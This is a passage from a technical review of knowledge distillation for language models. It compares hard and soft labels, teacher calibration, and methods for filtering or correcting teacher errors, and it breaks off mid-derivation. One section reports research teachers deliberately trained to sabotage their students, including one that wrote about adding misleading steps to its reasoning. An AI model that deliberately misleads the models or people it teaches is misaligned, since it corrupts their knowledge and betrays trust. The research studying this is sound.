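Word-level distillation doesn't separate uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about facts, because it treats a token that opens a sentence the same way as one that completes a date. A student's average confidence per token could therefore fall just because it has learned more ways to phrase things.

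Lower confidence in the date itself might not help either. Suppose the teacher gives the correct year a probability of 0.4 and two wrong years 0.3 each. A student that copies these probabilities and samples from them will write a wrong year 60% of the time. If it always picks the most probable year, it will be right, but it would also have been right with a confidence of 0.99. Lower confidence prevents a false statement only if it changes which answer is most probable, or if the model (or the software around it) uses the confidence to decide when not to answer.

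Kalai and colleagues proved a bound for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays. It leads to the same conclusion because it applies even to a perfectly calibrated model, unless the model abstains.

### Exact tokens and flexible tokens

If wording and facts call for different degrees of certainty, they may also call for different labels. In *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, Wang, Kacuila and colleagues (2026) argue that hard labels suit "bridges", positions where the next token must be exact, such as a plus sign in a calculation. They argue that soft labels suit "gardens", where several tokens will do, such as "excellent" or "great" in a conversation. In their experiments, the hard label is a single token sampled from the teacher.

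Small chances of error add up across bridges, where the student must produce an exact token. If each text has 50 bridges and the student gives wrong tokens a total probability of 2% at each one, 64% of the texts it samples will contain at least one mistake. Hard labels produce sharper distributions, which leave less probability for wrong tokens. At gardens, where many tokens are acceptable, this sharpness makes the student's output less varied and prevents few mistakes.

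Wang and colleagues make this precise through exposure bias, the difference between a student's loss on text it wrote itself and its loss on text the teacher wrote. To measure how much one token matters, they consider a teacher that must write token $a$ after some text $s$ but otherwise behaves normally. The sensitivity $\kappa(a\mid s)$ is the resulting increase in the student's loss, divided by the probability of reaching $s$. They then prove an upper bound:

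$$\text{exposure bias} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_s\Bigl[\sum_a \kappa(a\mid s)\,|p(a\mid s)-q(a\mid s)| + C\Bigl(\sum_a |p(a\mid s)-q(a\mid s)|\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here $p$ is the student's distribution, $q$ is the teacher's, and $C$ is a constant. A bridge is a position where the sensitivities add up to a large number, so any departure from the teacher does a lot of harm. The researchers also prove that some mixture of hard and soft labels gives a smaller bound than either gives alone. The proof assumes that training on soft labels alone leaves the student's probability too spread out. They saw this in their models, but it need not hold in general.

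Nobody can compute the exact sensitivities for a real language model, so Wang and colleagues built small artificial dialogue, mathematics and code tasks with a scripted teacher. In the dialogues, dates and required facts were among the positions that had to be exact. At the most sensitive fifth of positions, hard labels contributed 0.10 to the bound and soft labels 0.30. At the least sensitive fifth, hard labels contributed 0.015 and soft labels 0.005. Overall exposure bias was 0.064 with hard labels, 0.175 with soft labels and 0.047 with a mixture.

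They also tested mixtures on real models. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on four reasoning benchmarks:

| Training | Llama 8B → 1B | Qwen2.5 7B → 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels only | 16.4 | 52.5 |
| Soft labels only | 23.3 | 51.9 |
| Fixed mixture | 24.2 | 53.6 |
| Best adaptive method | 26.3 | 55.2 |

Soft labels alone were much better than hard labels for the Llama student and slightly worse for the Qwen student. The mixtures of soft and hard labels did better than either alone. The right weight for soft labels was 95% in the fixed mixture for the Llama student, but only 10% in a mixture for a coding model.

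One of the adaptive methods gives hard labels more weight where the teacher is confident, on the theory that confidence marks a bridge. It scored 53.8 on the Qwen pair. Reversing the rule lowered the score to 51.8, about the same as with soft labels alone, so it matters where hard labels get more weight. But their placement may explain less of the gain than the theory suggests, because regularizing entropy in the same way at every position scored 54.5 on the same pair, which is higher than the confidence rule and close to the best adaptive method.

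None of these experiments measured hallucination or calibration. The theory gives a reason to prefer hard labels for a date, but the confidence rule could choose soft labels instead. If the teacher doesn't know the date, it will spread its probability over several, and the rule will treat the position as one where several answers are acceptable. Real teachers are often unsure about facts that have only one right answer. The artificial tasks avoided this problem by design, because the scripted teacher gave its main choice a probability of 0.94 to 0.98 wherever the token had to be exact.

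### Tests on factual questions

The closest later test of soft labels on factual questions is *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026). It covers earlier stages of training than Nguyen and colleagues' fine-tuning. He, Yen and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 students on different proportions of hard labels, which were the actual next tokens in the training text, and soft labels from instruction-tuned teachers of 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters.

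When the students started from random weights, a moderate share of soft labels improved both reasoning and factual recall. In mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses a smaller, carefully chosen body of text, the students had already trained on four trillion tokens. Soft labels still improved reasoning at this stage, but no setting matched hard labels on factual recall. The next table compares hard labels with an equal mixture of hard and soft labels, using forward KL. All figures are percentages.

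| Stage and labels | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| After mid-training: hard only | 56.7 | 25.5 | 8.7 |
| After mid-training: mixed, 7B teacher | 53.9 | 24.7 | 8.4 |
| After mid-training: mixed, 13B teacher | 54.2 | 24.7 | 8.1 |
| After post-training: hard only | 53.3 | 21.6 | 7.5 |
| After post-training: mixed, 7B teacher | 51.9 | 22.2 | 8.1 |
| After post-training: mixed, 13B teacher | 54.1 | 23.2 | 8.0 |

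The disadvantage mostly disappeared after all the students had the same post-training, and with the 13B teacher it reversed. This was partly because the student trained on hard labels forgot more at that stage. The tests show that soft labels can leave a student with fewer correct facts, at least for a time, but they score correct answers and so don't measure whether the students became better at admitting ignorance.

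To explain the loss, He and colleagues sorted the facts into five groups by how sure the teacher was of each answer, measured by its entropy at the answer's first token. By the end of pretraining, an ordinary student had learned 67% of the facts in the group where the teacher was surest and 5% in the group where it was least sure. The teacher could therefore give little help with most of the facts left to learn in mid-training.

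On those facts, a soft label weakens the training signal. Suppose the student gives the correct token a probability of 0.01 and the teacher gives it 0.02. The hard label produces a gradient of 0.01 − 1 = −0.99. An equal mixture of the hard and soft labels has a target of 0.51 for that token, so the gradient is −0.50, about half as strong. He et al. measured roughly this ratio for the facts on which the teacher was least sure. A target below 1 should curb overconfidence, but it also slows the student's learning of facts that the training text states correctly.

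*Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports that distilled students memorized fewer training examples than students fine-tuned in the ordinary way, and that a higher distillation temperature reduced memorization further. Of 1,955 examples that a teacher had memorized and an ordinary student had not, the distilled student memorized only 18. Memorizing a passage is different from knowing a fact, and less memorization is often desirable, but a model can learn an arbitrary fact, such as a birthday, only by memorizing it.

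To fix this, He et al. distil only on the 20% of tokens where the teacher has the lowest entropy and use the actual next token everywhere else. With the 7B teacher, average reasoning accuracy rose from 26.1% with hard labels to 44.7%, while factual recall fell only from 30.3% to 29.3%. After post-training, this student had slightly better recall than the one trained only on hard labels.

This is nearly the reverse of Wang and colleagues' confidence rule, which gives soft labels more weight where the teacher is unsure. Both rules probably work because their hard labels come from different sources. Wang and colleagues take the hard label from the teacher, so if the teacher hasn't learned a date, the label is likely to be wrong and training on it would teach the student a guess. He and colleagues take it from the training text, which can contain the date even if the teacher hasn't learned it.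 Neither rule protects against a teacher that is confidently wrong, and *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) reports that students can inherit this overconfidence, which shows up as made-up facts.

Some evidence supports using hard labels even on tokens where the teacher is confident. When He and colleagues replaced the soft labels on those tokens with the teacher's most probable token, average factual recall rose by 1.3 points, to slightly above the level of ordinary training, but reasoning accuracy fell by 6.4 points. If a developer has reliable text, hard labels taken from it therefore seem best for facts, and soft labels seem more useful for the surrounding reasoning and wording.

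## What happens when the teacher is itself overconfident or wrong?

A soft label limits a student's confidence only if the teacher leaves some probability for other answers. Suppose a teacher gives "description" a probability of 0.99 for the pH question, instead of 0.70. A student that already gives it 0.98 has a gradient of 0.98 − 0.99 = −0.01, so training raises its confidence further, much as a hard label would.

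A teacher that is wrong does more harm. Suppose it gives "numeric value" a probability of 0.90 and "description" 0.05, although the annotators chose "description". If the soft label has 90% of the weight in the loss and the annotators' hard label has 10%, the student's target is 0.81 for "numeric value" and 0.145 for "description", so the student learns the mistake and most of the teacher's confidence in it.

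### Does a teacher's calibration affect its student?

*The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) trained two small image classifiers on CIFAR-100, each with 17 different teachers. The teacher's calibration error predicted the student's accuracy better than the teacher's own accuracy did, accounting for 92% of the variation in one student's accuracy and 90% in the other's, compared with 68% and 56% for teacher accuracy. The paper measured calibration error with a variant of ECE that also includes the probabilities of the answers the model did not choose.

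To explain the pattern, they treat an overconfident teacher's output as a mixture of calibrated probabilities and the hard label:

$$p = (1-k)\,p_{\text{cal}} + k\,y$$

Here $k$ is the strength of the overconfidence. If the soft label has weight $\lambda$ in the loss, the hard label's total weight becomes $1-\lambda+\lambda k$. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the hard label's weight is 0.1 under a calibrated teacher and 0.55 under a teacher with $k = 0.5$. The derivation assumes that the teacher's top answer is correct, which is usually true of images the teacher was trained on. When the top answer is wrong, the extra weight goes to that wrong answer.

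The 17 teachers differed in architecture as well as calibration, so the correlation doesn't show that calibration caused the difference. A second experiment is more informative. Kim, Park and colleagues divided each teacher's logits by 1.5 before ordinary distillation, which made the teacher less confident without changing any of its predictions. They report calibration for two pairs:

| Teacher → student | Teacher's ECE | Student's ECE | Student's accuracy |
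|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet32x4 → ShuffleNetV1 | 0.093 → 0.029 | 0.169 → 0.087 | 72.69% → 73.66% |
| WRN-40-2 → WRN-16-2 | 0.112 → 0.030 | 0.111 → 0.036 | 75.33% → 75.85% |

Softening the teacher cut the student's ECE by nearly half in the first pair and by about two-thirds in the second, but raised accuracy by less than a point in both. Across all 11 pairs tested on CIFAR-100 with standard distillation, it changed accuracy by between −0.16 and +2.17 points. Accuracy rose more for one pair on ImageNet. That student reached 68.58% with ordinary distillation, slightly worse than training without a teacher, and 71.55% with a softened teacher.

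The teacher may not have to be calibrated, only less confident. In the first teacher-student pair, softening made the teacher somewhat underconfident and raised its calibration error on the researchers' preferred measure from 0.081 to 0.131, but the student still improved. Kim, Park and colleagues suggest that an underconfident teacher offsets the hard labels in the rest of the loss. They did not compare their method with temperature scaling of the finished student, which takes less compute and might have improved its calibration as much.

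Similar ideas appeared earlier in image classification. *Rethinking the Knowledge Distillation From the Perspective of Model Calibration* (Yang and Song, 2021) proposed that large networks sometimes teach badly because they are overconfident. Correcting the teacher's temperature raised the student's accuracy in eight of nine teacher-student pairs and lowered it in one, but every change was less than half a point. In *Distilling Calibrated Student from an Uncalibrated Teacher*, Mishra, Krishna and Mishra (2023) did not change the teacher but changed the student's other training signal. One of their methods was mixup, which blends two images and trains the student to predict both labels in proportion. Their students had up to five times lower ECE than students trained from scratch, and were better calibrated than their teachers. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) also found that mixup partly corrected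 an overconfident teacher's influence.

### Correcting a language model's probabilities

Shum, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *FIRST*, applied teacher correction to language models. Their method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the teacher on the task.
2. At each position in the training text, keep only the teacher's five most probable tokens, which together hold over 95% of the probability on average.
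3. Try a range of temperatures on held-out questions and choose the one that gives the lowest ECE.
4. Train the student to match the five corrected probabilities.

The researchers compared FIRST with ordinary fine-tuning and with distillation from the same five tokens without correction. All the students had seven billion parameters. The table gives ECE and accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, after training on the same dataset:

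| Model | Llama 1 | Llama 2 | OpenLlama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (33B, 13B, 13B) | 0.102, 82.4% | 0.120, 81.6% | 0.132, 78.5% |
| Fine-tuned student | 0.118, 79.9% | 0.140, 76.8% | 0.105, 75.0% |
| Distilled, uncorrected | 0.094, 78.9% | 0.109, 80.0% | 0.092, 75.2% |
| FIRST | 0.029, 80.8% | 0.063, 80.3% | 0.050, 77.2% |

Uncorrected soft labels improved calibration only a little here, and on another dataset, BoolQ, they left the OpenLlama student worse calibrated than fine-tuning did (an ECE of 0.062 against 0.036). Most of the improvement came from correcting the teacher. Students trained on general instructions and tested on two unseen datasets also had a lower ECE with FIRST (0.029 to 0.082) than with fine-tuning (0.125 to 0.301).

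FIRST assumes that the teacher ranks tokens correctly and only its confidence is wrong, because a temperature cannot change which token comes first. In one of the paper's examples, all three students were asked whether Oslo or Helsinki is farther north, and all wrongly answered Oslo. The fine-tuned student's confidence was 0.92, the uncorrected student's 0.83 and the FIRST student's 0.52. The lower confidence would help only if software used it to filter out doubtful answers.

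The method also assumes that one temperature suits every token. The published formula applies the temperature to the five probabilities instead of to the logits. At a temperature of 0.3, the paper's example value, even a token with a probability of 1 gets a target of only 0.875. The other four tokens share the remaining 0.125, even in the middle of a date, where only one token is correct. Shum and colleagues' tests would not reveal any harm from this, because they scored a single token chosen from a short list.

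### Using correct labels to reshape the teacher

In *Trust the Uncertain Teacher*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) try to make the teacher less confident on hard examples while leaving it confident on easy ones. They first fine-tune it with a loss that puts extra weight on examples where it gives the correct answer a low probability. The loss also rewards the teacher for spreading out its probability on those examples.

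The second step limits the damage when the teacher's top answer is still wrong. Before training the student, the researchers move some of the wrong answer's probability to the correct answer. With their settings, the amount is

$$\delta = \min\bigl\{0.5\,p_{\text{wrong}},\; 0.7\,(p_{\text{wrong}} - p_{\text{right}})\bigr\}$$

Suppose the teacher gives "numeric value" 0.80 and "description" 0.10, and the correct label is "description". The two limits are 0.40 and 0.49, so the smaller amount, 0.40, moves from "numeric value" to "description". The student's targets become 0.40 for "numeric value" and 0.50 for "description", and the other four types keep their probabilities. At these settings the correct answer always ends up at least as probable as the teacher's wrong answer, so the step is a partial return to the hard label.

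The researchers tested the method on five text-classification datasets, including TREC, which uses the same six question types as the pH example. For the smaller of two students, average accuracy rose from 88.2% with ordinary soft labels to 92.5%. Reshaping the teacher alone gave 92.2%, and moving probability alone gave 91.7%. The benefit depended on the number of categories. On Banking77, which sorts customers' questions into 77 types, accuracy rose from 80.8% to 91.2%, but on a news dataset with four topics it fell slightly. On two tasks with only two categories, it rose by less than a point, probably because soft labels for two categories contain little information beyond the teacher's confidence in one of them.

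The calibration results are much less favourable than the paper's summary suggests. The main text reports ECE for wrong answers only, where the method did far better than three other distillation methods (0.277 on Banking77, against 0.747 to 0.858). But accuracy on wrong answers is zero by definition, so this figure is the student's mean confidence in its mistakes, which falls whenever the student becomes less confident about everything. Over all answers, the student's ECE on Banking77 was 0.359, against 0.039 to 0.076 for the other methods. The new method had the highest ECE on all five datasets because its students were underconfident, and it also had the worst Brier score on three of them.

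The student's confidence did become more useful for ranking answers. When a right and a wrong answer are picked at random from the Banking77 test, the right one has the higher confidence 92% of the time, compared with 83% for a student trained on ordinary soft labels. A developer could use the confidence to decide which answers to check, but should not read it as the probability that an answer is right. Since the student ranks answers well but its confidence is too low overall, temperature scaling after training might remove much of the ECE.

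Kim, Kim and colleagues also used the method to train a student on Banking77, then measured how well its confidence separated banking questions from questions in other datasets. When the confidence threshold was set to accept 95% of banking questions, the student wrongly accepted 24% of the questions from CLINC150, a dataset of general requests, compared with 30% for the best rival method. For MASSIVE, another dataset, the figures were 20% and 30%. This is evidence that the student is better at detecting unfamiliar questions, but not that it is better calibrated on them, because calibration compares confidence with accuracy and the experiment did not score answers to those questions.

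Both steps require the correct label for every example, so the method only works on labelled classification data. If an annotator's label is wrong, the second step moves probability towards that wrong label.

### Skipping updates when the teacher is unsure

*Distilling What Matters* (Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty, 2026) introduces CaRE-KD, which uses the models' own uncertainty instead of correct labels. At each token, it compares how concentrated the teacher's and student's probabilities are. If the teacher's are at least as concentrated, the loss is forward KL. Otherwise it is reverse KL, which penalizes the student less for leaving out some of the tokens an uncertain teacher spreads its probability over.

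A second rule determines whether to train on a batch of text, based on how much each model's predictions disagree across several runs with random parts of the model disabled (dropout). The disagreement is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the separate runs. If every run divides its probability equally between "great" and "excellent", both entropies are 0.69 and the disagreement is zero. If half the runs put all their probability on "1998" and half put it all on "1989", the averaged prediction still has an entropy of 0.69, but each run has an entropy of zero, so the disagreement is 0.69. The disagreement can therefore stay low when the model is only choosing between wordings, and still rise with some doubts about facts.

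CaRE-KD skips the update when the teacher's disagreement is high compared with its own past values and the student's is low compared with its own. It can therefore skip an update even when the teacher is more certain than the student in absolute terms.

The researchers asked another model, GPT-5-Mini, to score the factuality of the students' answers from 0 to 100. The table gives averages over four sets of instructions:

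| Teacher → student | Forward KL | Best of three other fixed losses | CaRE-KD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 1.5B → 0.1B | 16.7 | 19.5 | 21.0 |
| GPT-2 1.5B → 0.8B | 15.7 | 16.9 | 19.1 |
| OPT 2.7B → 125M | 15.5 | 20.2 | 18.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B → 2B | 18.2 | 21.1 | 21.6 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B → 3B | 27.9 | 35.3 | 33.8 |

CaRE-KD beat forward KL in all five comparisons and the best alternative in three. The researchers describe its advantage as robustness, because each fixed loss does badly on at least one pair of models. However, all the factuality scores are low, and most of the models are old and small.

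It is doubtful that skipping updates protects students from the teacher's false statements. When Sengupta and colleagues scored the teacher's own text, its factuality was 25.2 where the rule skipped the update and 28.6 elsewhere, but the difference was not statistically significant. A second check also found no significant link, and the researchers don't claim that the rule picks out false statements. They measured the effect of skipping by itself only through overlap with reference answers. Skipping improved the average overlap for all five students trained with CaRE-KD's loss, but reduced it for all five trained with forward KL. It also added 42% to training time for instruction-following and about 170% for code.

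CaRE-KD's main results also don't include a calibration error, although the paper concludes that its students are better calibrated. On one set of instructions, the student's answers varied less between runs than the teacher's (average disagreement of 0.077 versus 0.52), but a model can be consistently wrong. A smoother version of the switch between the two KL losses adds a term that can push the student to become more confident when the teacher is unsure, which helps if the student was right and hurts if it was wrong. CaRE-KD therefore assumes that a confident student should be protected from an unsure teacher, which is risky if the goal is to reduce the student's overconfidence.

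### Can uncertainty identify bad targets?

In *When Are Teacher Tokens Reliable?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a teacher's uncertainty identifies harmful targets. They used Qwen3-4B as both student and teacher, and showed the teacher the correct answer to each mathematics problem. In correct solutions written by the student, they found positions where the teacher was unsure of the next token. At each position, they replaced the student's token with one of the teacher's preferred alternatives, let the student finish the solution, and checked whether the final answer was still right.

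Of 279 high-entropy positions, 271 were harmless and 8 misled the student. Entropy and disagreement between dropout runs barely distinguished the two groups, each scoring 0.51 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The position's place in the solution scored 0.83, because the harmful cases came early. These figures are rough because there were only 8 harmful cases, and entropy had little chance to succeed because the researchers had already selected positions with high entropy. Still, the experiment suggests that most uncertainty in mathematical reasoning reflects a choice between good routes, so a rule that discards all uncertain positions would lose useful supervision.

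The experiment did not look at positions where the teacher was sure, which is where a confidence rule is most dangerous. If a teacher gives a false date a probability of 0.99 in every dropout run, its entropy and disagreement are close to zero. CaRE-KD would then apply forward KL instead of skipping the update, so the student would learn to be just as confident in the false date. FIRST might reduce the confidence but would keep the date. *When Teachers Mislead* (2026) similarly objects that entropy and the gap between teacher and student measure how strong or different a training signal is, but not whether it is grounded in the input. It proposes removing only tokens whose signal is poorly grounded in the input and strongly affects the student.

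### How often teachers favour wrong answers

*Distillation Traps and Guards* provides some evidence of how often an unaltered teacher gives bad guidance. The researchers had students from the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families write 16 answers to each question, and compared answers that ended correctly with answers to the same question that ended wrongly. They scored each answer by reverse KL over the whole text:

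$$\sum_t \log\frac{p(a_t\mid s_t)}{q(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Here $p$ is the student's probability of the token $a_t$ after the text so far, $s_t$, and $q$ is the teacher's. On-policy distillation with this loss favours answers with lower scores. The wrong answer had a lower score than the correct one for between 22% of questions (Gemma 3 27B on mathematics) and 66% (Qwen3 32B on superGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge).

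Larger teachers were not reliably better. On superGPQA, the wrong answer had the lower score for 60% of questions with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher and 66% with the 32-billion-parameter one. These figures are better evidence that this loss often favors the wrong answer than that the teacher prefers it, which is how the paper describes these cases. The score also depends on the student's probabilities, and an answer's length can affect it because it adds up a term for every token.

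The finding mentioned earlier, that students can inherit overconfidence and make up facts, comes from the same paper's experiments with teachers that were deliberately altered to teach badly. The researchers fine-tuned each teacher with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers and for text to which a small model would assign low probability. The altered teachers remained accurate, but their students got much worse. On one set of mathematics problems, Gemma 3 4B scored 41.3% before distillation and 16.5% after it, while its altered teacher scored 64.9%. One altered Qwen3 teacher solved a simple problem correctly and then wrote about adding misleading steps to its reasoning.

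The researchers examined questions that these students had answered correctly before distillation and got wrong afterwards. They found three kinds of failure:

- **Made-up facts.** Students wrote fluent but false answers, mostly to questions that required knowledge. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning had rewarded the teachers for guessing and that distillation passed on the habit.
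- **Collapse of self-correction.** Students reached the right answer, began to check it and then changed it to a wrong one. When the teacher continued from the same text, it kept the right answer 89% to 95% of the time.
- **Local breakdown.** Students repeated words or phrases and drifted away from the required format.

The teachers had been altered to cause failures, and the researchers examined only failed answers, so the results do not show how common such failures are in ordinary distillation. The researchers also did not separately test the hypothesized link between made-up facts and the teacher's overconfidence.

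Reversing the last part of the reward produced teachers that taught better. These teachers earned rewards for correct answers and for writing text that a small model would find likely. The researchers call this "calibration", but they mean fitting the teacher to the student, not matching confidence to accuracy. The table compares average accuracy, in percent, after on-policy distillation with reverse KL:

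| Student and task | Before distillation | Original teacher | Altered teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, mathematics | 41.3 | 49.5 | 52.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B, MMLU-Pro | 34.4 | 39.2 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, mathematics | 52.6 | 50.2 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, MMLU-Pro | 29.7 | 45.7 | 54.6 |

The altered teachers also gave better guidance by the paper's own measure. The share of questions on which a wrong answer scored better than the correct one fell in all eight combinations of teacher and task tested. For Qwen3 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, it fell from 48% to 37%.

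However, the altered teachers had also become more accurate. The Gemma teacher's score on MMLU-Pro rose from 52.8% to 63.1%, so its student may have improved because the teacher was more accurate, because its text was easier to imitate, or both. Greater accuracy can't be enough on its own, since the teachers altered to teach badly also improved on this test. The main comparison lacks a teacher rewarded only for correct answers, which would be needed to separate the two effects. The results also measure only accuracy and overall answer quality, so they don't show whether the better students were less overconfident or made up fewer facts.

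### Checking the teacher against something else

Detecting a teacher's confident mistakes requires information beyond its confidence. Kim, Kim and colleagues use correct labels to detect them. *Verify Before You Distill* (2026) checks the teacher's reliability on each prompt. If the teacher passes, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities at every token. If it fails, the student learns only from a verifier that scores the finished answer, which is less informative because every token gets the same score. This approach suits mathematics and code, where a program can often check the result, but few open-ended factual questions have such a verifier.

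A teacher's internal activations sometimes contain the correct answer even when its output is wrong. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, Brown and Russell (2026) trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the correct answer from those activations. On algebra word problems, the probe was right 52% of the time, compared with 45% for the teacher's own output. Students trained on the probe's probabilities were more accurate than students trained on the teacher's. The main version of the probe needs correct labels for its own training. It can recover only information in the teacher's activations, so it can't supply a date the teacher never learned, and neither can changing the temperature.

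## Does it help to let the teacher name several possible labels?

A teacher that must give one label will sometimes guess, and a student trained on a wrong guess gets no sign that another answer was possible. If the teacher can list several labels, the right one is more likely to be among them. Xia and colleagues used this idea in a method called CanDist, which produced more accurate students on six classification tasks. They did not measure whether those students were also less overconfident, and the way CanDist trains them gives some reason to doubt that they were.

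### How often the list contains the right label

The main teacher was GPT-3.5. Xia and colleagues gave it their two prompts, "add if unsure" and "list all", and measured coverage, the share of training examples whose list contains the correct label. The table gives coverage, with the average number of labels per list in brackets:

| Task | Categories | One label | Add if unsure | List all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
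| TREC (question types) | 6 | 71.1% | 74.7% (1.07) | 89.1% (1.70) |
| Medical Abstracts (conditions) | 5 | 62.3% | 79.1% (1.56) | 89.0% (1.95) |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) | 14 | 95.4% | 98.6% (1.37) | 99.3% (1.75) |
| AGNews (news topics) | 4 | 88.7% | 94.5% (1.30) | 97.2% (1.70) |
| RCT (roles of sentences in medical abstracts) | 5 | 65.2% | 75.2% (1.56) | 79.2% (1.81) |
| Banking77 (customers' questions) | 77 | 66.1% | 77.0% (1.74) | 80.1% (2.00) |

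GPT-3.5's extra labels were right more often than random labels would have been. On TREC, "list all" added an average of 0.70 labels per question and raised coverage of the right answers by 18 percentage points. The same number of random labels would have raised it by about 4 points.

A list of every category would have perfect coverage but be useless, so the researchers also measured how much each list narrows the choice. For a task with $C$ categories and a list of $|s|$ labels, the narrowing score is $(C-|s|)/(C-1)$, which is 1 for a single label and 0 for a list of all $C$. They combined the average narrowing score with coverage in an F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two). On TREC, "list all" raised F1 from 83.1 to 87.5. On AGNews it lowered F1 from 94.0 to 85.7, because with only four topics, adding a second label reduces the narrowing score from 1 to 2/3.

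### Getting from a list to one answer

Researchers call this kind of problem partial-label learning: each example comes with several candidate labels, and only one is right. *Investigating ECG Diagnosis with Ambiguous Labels using Partial Label Learning* (2025) divides the methods into those that treat all candidates equally and those that try to identify the true one. CanDist starts with equal treatment and then tries to identify the true label. Its student is usually RoBERTa-Base, a small language model, which learns as follows:

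1. **Equal weights.** At first, every label on a list gets the same target probability, so two candidates get 0.5 each.
2. **Reweighting.** From then on, the targets are the student's own probabilities for the candidates, rescaled to add up to 1. *Mixed Blessing* (2024) describes this rule as widely used in partial-label learning.
3. **Filtering.** If the student's most probable label is not on the teacher's list, the example is probably one where the teacher missed the right answer, and CanDist sets it aside.
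4. **Sharpening.** Within each predicted category, CanDist picks out the examples with the lowest loss (between 40% and 60% of them, depending on the task) and makes their targets more concentrated by applying a temperature below 1.
5. **Confident cases.** If the student becomes very confident about an example that CanDist had set aside, the example returns with the student's prediction as a hard label.

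Suppose the teacher lists "description" and "numeric value" for the pH question. The student gives them probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10, and each of the other four types 0.15. "Description" is the student's top answer and is on the list, so the example passes the filter. Rescaling gives targets of 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 and 0.10/0.40 = 0.25. Sharpening at a temperature of 0.5 squares these targets and rescales them, which gives 0.9 and 0.1. CanDist itself uses a temperature of 0.85, which gives 0.78 and 0.22.

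Training a student on its own predictions can work because neural networks tend to learn common patterns before they memorize exceptions. If most questions asking for a definition have "description" on their candidate lists, while the other candidates vary, the student will first learn to favour "description" for those questions.

### How much accuracy improved

Accuracy on the test sets, in percent and averaged over three runs, was:

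| Task | Student, one label | FreeAL, one label | CanDist, add if unsure | CanDist, list all | Student, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 81.0 | 82.3 | 83.1 | 87.8 | 97.8 |
| Medical Abstracts | 63.5 | 64.1 | 64.2 | 64.2 | 64.5 |
| DBpedia | 97.6 | 97.9 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 98.8 |
| AGNews | 88.3 | 88.6 | 89.5 | 88.8 | 92.3 |
| RCT | 67.7 | 68.3 | 69.8 | 70.6 | 84.5 |
| Banking77 | 72.4 | 74.6 | 76.3 | 76.0 | 93.3 |

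The fairest comparison is with FreeAL, an earlier method that distils single labels, because CanDist borrows two of its training techniques that plain single-label distillation lacks. These are mixup and a loss that rewards the student for giving the same answer after a text is translated into another language and back. With the better of its two prompts, CanDist beat FreeAL by 5.5 points on TREC and by 0.1 to 2.3 points on the other tasks.

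The headline result on TREC is therefore unusual, and even there the student was 10 points behind one trained on human labels. The gap was 14 points on RCT and 17 on Banking77, the two tasks where even the longer lists missed the right label about a fifth of the time. On Medical Abstracts and DBpedia, the CanDist student almost matched one trained on human labels, but single-label distillation was already within about a point on both. On Medical Abstracts, "list all" raised coverage by 27 points but accuracy by less than one. The categories there may be hard to predict from the text, since even a student trained on human labels reached only 64.5% accuracy.

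CanDist also used some human labels, because the researchers chose some training settings using labelled validation sets. But it can replace a fair amount of annotation. On TREC, it did better than most of the active-learning methods they tested (which choose examples for people to label) when those methods had human labels for a tenth of the training questions, or about 545.

The researchers also added CanDist's steps one at a time, using "list all". These are the test accuracies:

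| Steps used | TREC | Banking77 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights only | 82.5 | 71.4 |
| + reweighting | 85.5 | 74.9 |
| + filtering | 86.6 | 75.1 |
| + sharpening | 87.1 | 75.0 |
| + choosing reliable examples within each category | 87.4 | 75.7 |
| + confident cases | 87.8 | 76.0 |

Most of the improvement came from reweighting. With equal weights alone, the Banking77 student was a point worse than one distilled from single labels, so a list of labels can hurt the student if it never learns which one is right.

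The teacher was not good at choosing the right label from its own candidates. When Xia and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 its "add if unsure" lists and asked it to choose, it was right 75.4% of the time on average over the six training sets, barely better than the 74.8% it got when asked for a single label from the start. The student's labels were right about 79% of the time. The student has the advantage of learning from the whole dataset, whereas the teacher sees each text with only a few examples.

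Another way to get a list is to ask for a single label many times and keep each distinct answer. On TREC, forty samples per question gave 84.3% coverage and a student with 82.3% accuracy, so "list all" did better with a single query. But the researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes repeated answers more alike, and a higher temperature might have produced better lists. "Add if unsure" had lower coverage than even five samples, yet its student scored 83.1%, or four more correct answers out of 500 than the student trained on forty samples. This small difference is weak evidence that prompted lists are better at equal coverage.

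Xia and colleagues tried two other teachers, on TREC only. With GPT-4o, "list all" reached 96.4% accuracy, compared with 93.8% for FreeAL and 97.8% for human labels. With Llama 3.1 8B, it reached 85.6%, compared with 82.7% for FreeAL. Both gains over FreeAL were about half as large as the gain with GPT-3.5. All three teachers are now old, and the gain may be smaller still with current models, at least on tasks as easy as TREC, because a stronger teacher makes fewer mistakes that extra labels could correct.

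### Why two labels can be better than one

Xia and colleagues support CanDist with a theorem adapted from *Rethinking Self-Distillation* (Jeong and Chung, 2025), which studied students with the same architecture as their teachers. In the theorem, a teacher learns from noisy labels. A student then learns from the teacher's two most probable labels, with a target of one half for each. The proof makes strong assumptions:

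- Both models have fixed internal features and train only a final linear layer, with a penalty on large weights.
- Any two examples from the same category are equally similar, and any two from different categories are equally similar but less so.
- The chance of each labelling error depends only on the true category.
- Categories are equally common, the number of examples is unlimited, and a linear approximation replaces softmax.

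The trained model's output for example $i$ is then a weighted average:

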